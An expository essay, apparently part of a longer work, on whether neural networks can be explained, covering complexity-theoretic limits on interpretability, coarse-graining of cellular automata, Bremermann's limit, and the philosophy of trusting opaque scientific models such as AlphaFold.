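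Rao concludes from these results that regulators face a "trilemma" because they cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. The argument applies only to models more complex than a person can grasp. Rao estimates a network's complexity from the number of weights and the precision of each, but this only sets a maximum. For example, the small network at the start of the subject has nine weights and offsets, but what it computes can be described in six words. Chaitin's result implies that nobody can prove that a particular large model's complexity is above any very high threshold, though it would be surprising if no such models existed.

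The "negligible error" condition is also hard to meet if an error on a single input violates it. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be contradictory for complex models, because it requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But a doctor can interpret one output without a simple formula that reproduces every output the system could give.

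The weakest step is to treat Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of how hard something is to understand, as Rao does in describing it as the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function. A telephone directory has high complexity because its numbers are arbitrary, but everyone understands what one is. By contrast, Rule 30 has very low complexity, yet nobody understands why its middle cell is black at one step and white at the next.

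### The argument from expert systems

Cheng reaches a stronger conclusion than Rao, that the valuable abilities of large language models (LLMs) are exactly the ones that nobody can explain. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain an LLM.
2. There would then be a set of rules, readable by people, that described its behaviour for every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s. Developers built these by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as "if… then…" rules.
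4. But expert systems are much weaker than LLMs.
5. So no such set of rules can cover everything an LLM does.

The problem is in the fourth step. The rules people managed to write down in the 1980s were weaker than today's LLMs, but that doesn't show that every possible set of readable rules is weaker. Until 2020, the chess program Stockfish judged positions by rules its programmers had written, and it was far stronger than any chess program of the 1980s. Trained networks also contain readable rules that no specialist supplied, such as the circuit that Gao and colleagues found for closing quotation marks.

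Cheng argues that an LLM cannot explain itself, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Cheng takes to mean that a complex formal system cannot fully describe itself from within. Gödel proved something narrower, that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. This does not prevent a system from containing a complete description of itself. Programmers have written programs that print their own source code, and von Neumann designed an automaton that used a description of itself to build a copy.

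A larger system might be able to explain a smaller one. Cheng objects that someone would then have to explain the larger system, and so on for ever, but people can check an explanation without knowing how its author arrived at it. If an AI system claimed that a model identifies the state before it names the capital, researchers wouldn't need to understand that system to test the claim. They could swap Texas for California, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

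Cheng's most persuasive argument is less formal and draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 observation that people know more than they can tell. Cheng illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese parable. Each of his cuts depends on the angle of his wrist, the wear on the blade, the gap between the bones and much else, and the best value of each depends on all the others. A manual that covered every combination would be too thick to use. Some LLM skills may well be like this, but researchers would have to establish that for each skill. Cheng calls the parameters of LLMs "incompressible" without offering evidence, and accepts that interpretability research is still worthwhile for finding the most dangerous blind spots.

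### Trained networks do compress

There is good evidence that many networks are larger than they need to be. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues used a method called pruning to remove about nine-tenths of the weights from AlexNet, an image classifier, reducing them from 61 million to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. By also storing the remaining weights more compactly, they reduced the file from 240 megabytes to 6.9. Another method is distillation, in which developers train a small network to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, which was distilled from the language model BERT, is 40 per cent smaller and kept 97 per cent of BERT's score on a standard set of language tests.

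The smaller networks do not give exactly the same outputs as the originals, so they are consistent with Rao's theorem. They do count against the idea that the weights are like coin tosses, because nobody could discard nine-tenths of a random string and keep most of its function. But the compressed networks are still not readable, since 6.9 megabytes of text would fill more than 3,000 pages.

Even a very short description may explain nothing. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random weights. In principle, anyone who had the training program, the starting point of its random-number generator and the exact details of the computers' arithmetic could regenerate every weight. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most the length of those instructions, which is probably far less than the length of its weights. Yet a chess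 player who read the training program would learn nothing about why AlphaZero sacrificed a bishop. As with rule 30, the instructions are short, but working out their results takes an enormous amount of computation. For a language model, the instructions would also have to include the training text, which is often longer than the weights.

### Simple laws on a larger scale

Rao's theorem and Wolfram's irreducibility both concern complete and exact knowledge of what a system does. Physicists usually want less. They can predict the pressure in a tyre without knowing the position of every molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for simpler laws that similarly ignore fine detail in cellular automata, including ones that seem irreducible.

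They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells, replaced each block with a single coarse cell using a fixed scheme, and looked at the result only every *N* steps. This works if the coarse cells always follow a rule of their own. In Ashby's terms, the coarse automaton is then a homomorphism of the original.

Rule 146 is a good example. A cell becomes black if the pattern around it is 001, 100 or 111, and white otherwise, and the result looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three, and counted a block as black only if all three of its cells were. To see why this works, suppose that three cells in a row are black and consider what came before:

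- The pattern around the middle cell can't have been 001, because the pattern one place to the right would then have been 010 or 011, and both give white.
- It can't have been 100 either, because the pattern one place to the left would have been 010 or 110, and both give white.
- So it was 111, and the cells on either side can only be black if their patterns were 111 as well.

Three black cells in a row therefore come only from five, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. After three steps, a block is black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black before, which is rule 128. Anyone who tracks only the solid black blocks can predict them by subtraction, even though the automaton looks random. A small change to the starting row can alter the fine pattern without limit, but it does not affect the coarse law if it leaves the coarse blocks the same.

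Coarse cells can also correspond to something familiar. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. When each coarse cell covers a block of two cells, it can contain no cars, one car or two. These three states roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam, and the coarse cells follow their own law.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse law for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. Many of the 240 were already simple, so 240 is not the number of irreducible automata that turned out to be predictable. Some of the coarse laws are also trivial, such as one for Rule 110. This rule can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general procedure can answer every question about its future. But the pattern 01010 can never appear after the start, so an observer who looks only for that pattern can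 correctly predict that she will never see it again. The researchers accept that this is trivial and give a better example, a universal automaton with 14 colours designed by Albert and Culik. Its coarse version tracks only three types of lasting structure.

The 16 rules for which the search failed were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions with black and white exchanged. Rule 30 is Wolfram's best-known example. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had run out of computing power, because they could try every two-colour scheme only for blocks of up to four cells. They also had some numerical evidence that nearly all automata have a coarse law at a large enough scale, but could not prove it.

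*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the search to blocks of seven cells. The original method would have taken about 10²⁷ years, but the new one abandons a scheme as soon as part of it fails, and it ran on an ordinary laptop. The search found 56 new links between rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, but it still found no coarse-graining for the same 16 rules. Either these rules need larger blocks or more colours, or they have no coarse law at all.

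The features that researchers extract from neural networks are an attempt at the same kind of simplification, though a much less exact one. Rule 146 is encouraging because it shows that some aspect of a system can follow a simple law even when the system looks very complicated. However, that aspect may not be one people want to know about, as Rule 110 shows.

### The star cluster

Ashby had considered the same difficulty in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He noted that Newton's theory of gravity solves every problem about orbiting bodies in principle, but is very hard to apply to three bodies and takes too much work to apply to half a dozen. Yet astrophysicists want to understand clusters of 20,000 stars.

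Ashby advised a scientist in this position to choose his questions carefully, because the answer he first asks for may be useless to him. A beginner asks what the cluster will do, which means the path of every star. Three coordinates for each of 20,000 stars at 1,000 moments would come to 60 million numbers, and a beginner given volumes of these tables would realise that he had no use for them. He usually wants to know something like whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc. Ashby pointed out that mathematicians had developed methods, many from topology, that can answer some questions of this kind without working out the paths. He hoped that psychologists would find similar methods for the brain.

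But a simple question can be hard to answer. Whether a given starting row of rule 110 will ever settle into a fixed, quiet pattern is a yes-or-no question, but Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that such questions are undecidable for universal automata. Ashby's advice works when the answer doesn't depend on most of the details, as with the shape of a star cluster, which would hardly change if one star took a different path. It probably works for asking whether a skin classifier relies on rulers, because the effect would show up across many photographs. It may not work for asking whether a chatbot will ever explain how to make a poison, because the answer could depend on a single prompt that nobody has tried.

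## How hard is it to find an explanation that exists?

The box with the 40-digit code has a complete description that fits on one line, but an experimenter who can only press its buttons might need 35 years to find it. Someone who could trace the wiring would probably find it the same day. The developers of a neural network can already see its wiring, but even if a short explanation exists, whether they can find it depends on how many possibilities there are and whether anyone knows how to search them without checking every one.

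### Bremermann's limit

Ashby took up the problem of very large searches in the 1960s, after the mathematician and biophysicist Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a physical limit on computing. Bremermann conjectured in a chapter of *Self-Organizing Systems-1962* (1962) that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass.

A machine has to represent information physically, for instance by the energy of some component. By Einstein's equation, a machine of mass *m* has at most mc² of energy to use for this. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time of at least h/ΔE, where *h* is Planck's constant. The faster the machine works, the coarser its energy steps must be, and so

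bits per second ≤ mc²/h

For one gram this is about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷, which Bremermann rounded up. Physicists have since rejected his reading of the uncertainty principle. But Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later worked out how fast a physical system can change between distinguishable states, and their limit is only about four times higher.

The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams. Bremermann put its age at between one and ten billion years, and ten billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds. A computer with the Earth's mass, running at the limit for all that time, could have processed

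2 × 10⁴⁷ × 6 × 10²⁷ × 3 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 4 × 10⁹² bits

People usually round this up to 10⁹³, the figure in Fischer's (2018) *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*.

A 20 by 20 grid of lamps, each on or off, can show 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. If the Earth-sized computer had used one bit for each pattern, it would by now have processed fewer than one in 10²⁷ of them, though it could have finished a 17 by 17 grid. A bigger computer would hardly help. According to *Transcomputational Problems* (2015), adding less than 30 to the exponent of 10⁹³ is enough to exceed the scale of the known universe, and a 21 by 21 grid can show more than 10¹³² patterns.

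Fischer quotes Ashby's 1964 remark that "Everything material stops at 10¹⁰⁰". Ashby then defined a systems theorist as a man with resources below that figure who faces problems far above it. According to the page on *Bremermann's limit* in his journal's index, he concluded in 1966 that nobody can study an arbitrary relation with a "cylindrance" above 270. Cylindrance was his measure of, roughly, how many variables a person has to consider together. A table of an arbitrary relation among 270 on-off variables would have about 2 × 10⁸¹ entries.

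An entry from 1965 gives the largest number of possibilities from which anyone could physically select one as 1 followed by about 10⁴⁷ zeros. The lamp grid has far fewer patterns, about 10¹²⁰, and selecting one takes only 400 bits, one for each lamp. The number 10¹²⁰ matters only to someone who has to search through the patterns one at a time.

Often nobody has to check every pattern. Suppose each of the 400 lamps adds a fixed amount to a score, or subtracts one, when it is on, and someone wants the pattern with the highest score. She can decide about each lamp separately, which takes 400 easy decisions. If the value of each lamp depends on which others are on, there may be no such shortcut. *Transcomputational Problems* says it will explain why Bremermann's limit "is not a limit".

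Glanville used the limit to argue that strict control of even a modest system is hopeless. If each of 30 pupils has a brain with a billion possible states, the class has 10²⁷⁰, and no teacher could match them all. Fischer objects that people get by because they ignore nearly all the possibilities, just as a chess player considers a few moves where a computer might examine millions. Bremermann had similarly thought that scientists would need "tricks" for discarding unpromising possibilities, and that homomorphism, the kind of simplification Ashby had described, might be central to them.

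### Fast methods and hard problems

Each lamp could stand for a unit in a small neural network, and be on if that unit belongs to the circuit that explains some behaviour. A network with 400 units has about 10¹²⁰ possible circuits. Computational complexity theory studies when a search like this can be done without checking every possibility.

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. Trying every pattern of *n* lamps takes 2ⁿ steps, which is not polynomial. At a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

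| Size *n* | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |
| 400 | 0.06 seconds | about 10¹⁰⁴ years |

A computer a thousand times faster could try every pattern of only about ten more lamps in the same time.

Some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. Suppose a museum has *k* guards to place at the junctions of its corridors, and every corridor needs a guard at at least one of its ends. Anyone can check a proposed plan by going through the corridors one by one. But nobody knows a method that finds a working plan, or shows that there is none, in polynomial time for every museum.

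NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a person can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The guard problem, known as vertex cover, is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method. This conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven, and the hardness results about neural networks depend on it.

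### Questions about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagined a journal that uses a program to reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would have got her paper accepted. She might also ask for the shortest sufficient reason, which is the fewest facts about the paper that guarantee rejection whatever the rest of it is like, such as "more than 10 pages and type smaller than 11 point". Or she could ask how many possible papers with certain features the program would accept.

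The researchers worked out how hard such questions are for three types of program that take a list of yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Decision diagrams, which include decision trees, check one input at a time and branch on its value. A perceptron is a single unit that compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. A multilayer network has more units between the inputs and the output, like the small networks described earlier.

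| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Shortest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this reason sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many would it accept? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, and would stay hard even for someone who could get the answer to any NP problem in a single step. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer comes with easily checked evidence. For example, one accepted paper with 11 pages and tiny type would refute the journal's reason. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP, and people generally believe its hardest problems are harder than any others in the table.

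Multilayer networks are never easier to explain than the other two models, which fits the common opinion that they are the least interpretable. The two simpler models do not rank as clearly. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, which people often recommend because they can read it. Barceló and colleagues also found, under a further unproved assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, that the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. They do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people.

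### A museum inside a network

Stated exactly, the first question is whether flipping at most *k* entries of a given input *x*, made of zeros and ones, can change a multilayer network's output. Deciding this is NP-complete.

The problem is in NP because a person can check a proposed change by running the network before and after it. To prove that it is NP-hard, Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any guard problem into a question about a network. They build the network from logic gates, but a slightly simpler one also works. Suppose the museum has junctions A, B, C and D in a row, with a corridor between each and the next. The network has an input for each junction, which is 1 if there is a guard there, and a unit for each corridor:

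h_AB = max(0, 1 − x_A − x_B)
h_BC = max(0, 1 − x_B − x_C)
h_CD = max(0, 1 − x_C − x_D)
y = max(0, 1 − h_AB − h_BC − h_CD)

Each *h* is 1 if its corridor has no guard at either end, and 0 otherwise, so *y* is 1 only when every corridor has a guard.

| Guards at | h_AB | h_BC | h_CD | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nowhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

So the smallest change to the all-zero input that turns the output from 0 to 1 corresponds to the smallest set of guards that covers the museum, which here is two guards. A computer can quickly build the network for any museum, since the network needs only one unit per corridor and one for the output. This means a polynomial-time method that found the smallest change for every network would also solve every guard problem, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

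The rule "output 1 if every corridor has a guard" fully explains the network in the proof. Yet a reader who knows this rule still can't quickly say how few guards a museum with 400 junctions needs. A person can therefore understand a network without being able to answer a question about it quickly, so the difficulty of the question is a poor measure of how well anyone understands the network.

### Finding a circuit

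One problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) is to decide whether a multilayer network contains a circuit of at most *u* neurons that would give the same output on a particular input if all the other neurons were removed. This problem is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Both versions remain intractable for networks with few layers, and counting the circuits is also hard.

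Even when finding the smallest solution to a problem is NP-hard, finding one close to it can be easy. The museum manager can pick any uncovered corridor, put a guard at both ends, and repeat until none is left. Every possible plan needs a guard at at least one end of each corridor she picked, so she never uses more than twice the minimum. For small circuits, Adolfi and colleagues proved that several kinds of approximation are impossible if the usual conjectures are true. No polynomial-time method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or get as close to it in proportion as the researcher likes. Those two results alone don't rule out a method that always comes within twice the smallest size, as the manager's does.

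They also found questions that can be answered quickly. One is which neurons respond to every picture in one set and to none in another, which can be answered by checking each neuron in turn. Another is whether a behaviour survives the removal of any small number of neurons from a chosen group. The work grows exponentially with the size of the group but not with the size of the network, so a group of 20 takes at most about a million tests.

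A quasi-minimal circuit is probably the most useful option. It gives the same output as the network on the chosen input, and the researcher knows at least one neuron in it whose removal changes that output. The researcher can look for one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one removed back. With 400 neurons, this takes at most 400 runs instead of 10¹²⁰. But the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing.

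Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain why existing tools work as well as they do. An automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 removes a network's components one at a time, leaving each one out if the behaviour hardly changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This would account for circuits that contain unnecessary parts, or that match the network on the researcher's examples but fail on others. The explanation is reasonable, though poor methods or badly chosen parts could also produce these failures.

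### Why Rice's theorem does not settle it

People sometimes cite a stronger result, Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "poison". If one existed, we could use it to find out whether any given program ever finishes. We would delete the program's print commands, add a line at the end that prints "poison", and run the checker on the result. It would answer yes exactly when the original program finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether every program finishes.

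Both proofs depend on programs that might run forever. A skin classifier takes a photograph of a fixed size, performs a fixed number of steps and stops. If the photograph has 10,000 pixels with 256 levels of brightness each, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible photographs. Because that number is finite, someone could in principle answer any question about the classifier's outputs by testing every photograph, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Bremermann's limit rules out testing them all, but a cleverer method might need far fewer steps.

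An AI system that writes and runs its own programs, with no limit on time or memory, is closer to the case Rice's theorem covers. Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all such systems. It may still be possible to prove a needed fact about a particular system.

### From the worst case to the usual one

Similarly, NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time method works for every network, but the networks a method fails on may be ones that nobody would train. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation and suggest looking for the features that make a model difficult to interpret in practice.

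Training a neural network can be hard in the worst case and still be practical. The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that it is NP-complete to decide whether a certain network of just three units has weights that fit a given set of examples. Yet developers train large networks every day, using a method that has no general guarantee of success but usually finds weights that are good enough.

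Another example is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is to find values for a set of true-or-false variables that make a formula true. It is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use SAT programs to check chip designs with many thousands of variables. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the search for a circuit that works on one input into a SAT problem and use the same programs. Researchers can't efficiently translate the search for a circuit that works on every input unless a widely held conjecture is false.

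Adolfi and colleagues are less hopeful about ordinary networks than these examples might suggest. They accept that trained networks could have some structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also proved that no polynomial-time method can find the smallest circuits in all but a small number of cases, where "small" means that the number of failures grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Because the number of possible networks grows exponentially, a method that failed on one network in a million would eventually exceed that limit, but it would still be very useful to researchers.

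Redundancy is one structure that might help. If a network does the same job in many ways, a search is more likely to find one of them. But the researcher then has no obvious reason to prefer the circuit she found over the others. Méloux and colleagues had this problem when they found 85 circuits in a tiny network.

### Explanations found by machines

A capable AI system could run many more experiments than a human team and perhaps find better shortcuts. The hardness results would still apply to it, because they cover any method a computer can carry out. So we can realistically hope that AI systems will find good explanations of many networks, but not the best explanation of every one.

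People would then need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, for example, could score each rule that an AI system wrote for an individual weight on new text, so they did not have to take the rules on trust.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which are stronger than a good score because a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the inputs of interest have x₁ between 0 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5. The sum can't exceed 0.9, so the unit is 0 for all of these infinitely many inputs, and a circuit can leave it out without changing any of their outputs. This is harder to do through many layers, because the calculated ranges tend to widen at each layer until they are too wide to prove the claim, even when it is true.

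How hard it is to check a machine's explanation depends on what is claimed. To check that 30 neurons are enough to produce one verdict, someone can switch off the rest and see whether the verdict changes. Checking that no smaller set would do may require repeating the original search. Checking that a ragged edge guarantees the verdict "malignant", whatever the rest of the photograph shows, means determining whether a reason is sufficient, which is a coNP-complete problem.

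A machine can help with claims that are hard to check by supplying a proof along with its explanation. A person can then check each step with a small, well-understood program, without trusting the machine or knowing how it found the proof. The proof may be too long for a person to read, but computers already check many such proofs for mathematicians.

None of this guarantees that a doctor will understand the explanation. Even if someone proved that a circuit of 10,000 neurons matches the classifier on every photograph in some range, she would be no closer to knowing what the classifier looks for. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, they could predict that the answer would be Sacramento. A doctor can test an explanation this way only if it is simple enough for her to make predictions from it.

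## Can science rely on a model it cannot explain?

A doctor who can't learn how her skin classifier works may still have good reason to trust it if its diagnoses matched biopsy results for thousands of earlier patients. Scientists who use large simulations or neural networks are often in the same position. If a record of accurate results is enough for knowledge, science can rely on these models without explaining them, and it matters less whether anyone ever will.

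### Trusting a process for its record

Durán and Formanek argue in *Grounds for trust* (2018) that scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following every step. Under their view, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If scientists had to follow every step before believing a result, they would have to give up nearly everything they learn from large simulations.

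The idea is adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of a coffee machine. A reliable machine that makes a good espresso today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. A customer can tell whether a machine is reliable without knowing how it works, but only after trying more than one cup.

Goldman's theory doesn't require people to show that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists should be able to give reasons to believe that it is, and they suggest several. Programmers can verify that the code solves its equations correctly, and scientists can validate the results against measurements and check whether models built in different ways agree. Scientists can also draw on the past successes and failures of the techniques involved, and on expert judgement, which is usually a weak reason by itself.

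One example is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. The first represented individual people, and the second divided the population into regions linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population affected because it assumed that everyone within a region mixes evenly. The agreement is a reason to trust the predicted timing more than the predicted size. It is not conclusive, since both simulations started from the same initial conditions, and an error in those could have distorted both results.

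Durán and Formanek accept that each reason needs its own support, and say they cannot tell where this chain ends. They also point out that climate scientists often have too little data to validate a simulation thoroughly and so depend more on experts. A track record covers only the kind of task that produced it, so years of good espresso don't show that a machine makes good tea.

### Predicting the shape of a protein

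A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

Biologists have an unusually good way to test such predictions. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a competition called CASP have given entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found or will soon find, but have not published, so the entrants can't look up the answers or train on them. The main score is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to the right place, averaged over four cutoffs for "close" that range from 1 to 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In 2020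 the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results.

Biologists can check AlphaFold's accuracy without explaining how the network works. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, and biologists can check whether the parts with higher scores are more accurate. Experimenters can also test individual predictions. For example, a crystallographer often needs a rough guess at a protein's shape before she can interpret her X-ray data, and a badly wrong prediction won't fit the data.

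By 2022 DeepMind had released more than 200 million predicted protein shapes, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had determined. Nobody will check most of them, so biologists who use them are relying on AlphaFold's past accuracy. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared some of the predictions with crystal data. Many matched very closely, but others were wrong in places predicted with high confidence. They recommended treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses.

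The record is also weak evidence of how well AlphaFold predicts proteins unlike those in the tests. In 2022, Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters gave AlphaFold sequences containing mutations known to disrupt a protein's structure, and it still predicted the normal shape, possibly because it had learned mostly from proteins that fold successfully. A biologist studying how a mutation causes disease could be badly misled if she trusted the network because of its CASP score.

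### Using a network to find an idea

Scientists can also use a network to suggest a claim and then establish it by other means. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) bases his argument on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. He argues that opacity is a problem mainly in the context of justification.

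His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians can describe a knot by geometric quantities, such as the volume of a certain space around it, or by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called its signature. They suspected the two descriptions were connected but didn't know how. In 2021 a team trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the signature and the geometric quantities were probably connected.

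The team then measured how strongly each input affected the network's errors, and three quantities stood out. The mathematicians combined them into a new one, the "natural slope", and guessed at a formula that related it to the signature. They constructed knots that broke the formula, revised it, and finally proved that for some constant *c*, every knot of the relevant kind satisfies

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

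The injectivity radius measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. The signature is roughly half the slope, with a limit on how far off this can be. The proof does not use the network, so it would be equally valid if the idea had come from somewhere else.

Duede's other, less clear-cut example is a network that researchers trained in 2018 to forecast where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of locations scores 1, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts, including the maximum change in shear stress (the force per unit area that makes rocks slide past each other). Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant.

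A year later, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a formula that had two adjustable numbers, while the network had more than 13,000. The formula used only the distance from the earthquake and how far the fault had slipped. The network's high score was therefore a weaker sign of undiscovered physics than it had seemed, and a readable model would have made that obvious from the start. Their result doesn't refute Duede, who wants geophysicists to judge the new theory on its own evidence.

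Duede thinks opacity is a problem for protein prediction, because biologists treat the predicted shape as a finding. He thinks a good score on test data usually falls short of the standard of justification in most sciences, and that only seeing inside the network could make up the difference. That seems too strict for proteins, because a prediction that fits a crystallographer's X-ray data has excellent support from outside the network. His worry is more reasonable for the millions of predicted shapes that nobody will check, although a chemist can still use one to decide which experiment to do next.

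### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Scientists usually want to understand why something happens as well as know that it does. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that an opaque model can also help them understand why. In her view, the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain.

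She illustrates this with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for two groups of people. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

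This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they did, because discrimination by landlords or banks might be the real cause. Sociologists had to study people's actual preferences to find out, and years later they found limited evidence for the model. Looking more closely at the coins would not have answered the question. It also doesn't matter whether someone runs the model on a checkerboard or a computer, or in which programming language, so Sullivan concludes that a hidden implementation need not prevent understanding.

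The comparison between Schelling's model and neural networks has a weakness, because everyone who uses Schelling's model knows its main rule and lacks only the details, while usually nobody knows the main rule of a network. Sullivan mentions Deep Patient, a network that uses medical records to predict illnesses such as schizophrenia more accurately than competing models. To learn about the causes of schizophrenia from it, a psychiatrist would need evidence that what the network responds to is connected with those causes, and she can't look for that evidence until she has some idea of what it responds to.

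In a later paper, Sullivan says that the abstract, higher-level features behind a model's decisions matter, but its inner details do not. On this reading, a scientist who hopes to understand a disease through a network needs only a partial explanation of the network, not an account of every weight. A few well-chosen experiments might supply that explanation.

### Photographing a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope is a group of radio telescopes around the world that act like one instrument the size of the Earth. There are large gaps between them, so many images fit their data. Algorithms choose among these images by making assumptions, for example that the picture is fairly smooth. The work is slow. The famous picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87, published in 2019, used observations from 2017, and a picture published in 2025 used observations from 2021. Machine learning could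 speed this up, and Doboszewski and Elder ask when astronomers could trust the results.

They start with an easier case, a search for asteroid trails in old pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers found 1,488 trails, and researchers used their work to train a classifier, which then picked out 2,487 more. The scientists checked these and confirmed 1,701. Nearly a third were not confirmed, but this did little harm because people looked at each one. (Checking the trails that the classifier found does not reveal how many it missed.)

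Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method:

1. Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that its design and training may introduce.
3. It has passed tests in an area that scientists have already explored by other means.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first two conditions always apply. If a method also meets the third, astronomers can use it for more work of the same kind, such as watching M87's black hole for changes at the resolution they already have. For new kinds of work, they have no known answers to test against, so they need the fourth. A neural-network method called α-DPI could meet it, because older methods estimate the same features, such as the diameter of the bright ring.

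A method called PRIMO produced a picture of M87's black hole about twice as sharp as the original from the same observations. PRIMO isn't a neural network, and its algorithm is fairly transparent. But it learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes which fine details tend to accompany which broader shapes, and it uses those patterns to fill in what the telescopes missed. Doboszewski and Elder advise against trusting detail finer than the telescopes can resolve, since astronomers have no independent way to check it.

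The simulations can also be wrong. Astronomers tested simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, against 11 findings from observation, and no simulation matched them all. Six passed at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. The physics may be incomplete, one of the findings may be mistaken, or the computation may be too coarse, and the astronomers couldn't tell which. A good record can make opacity harmless while a model works, but people need to know how the model works to repair it when it fails.

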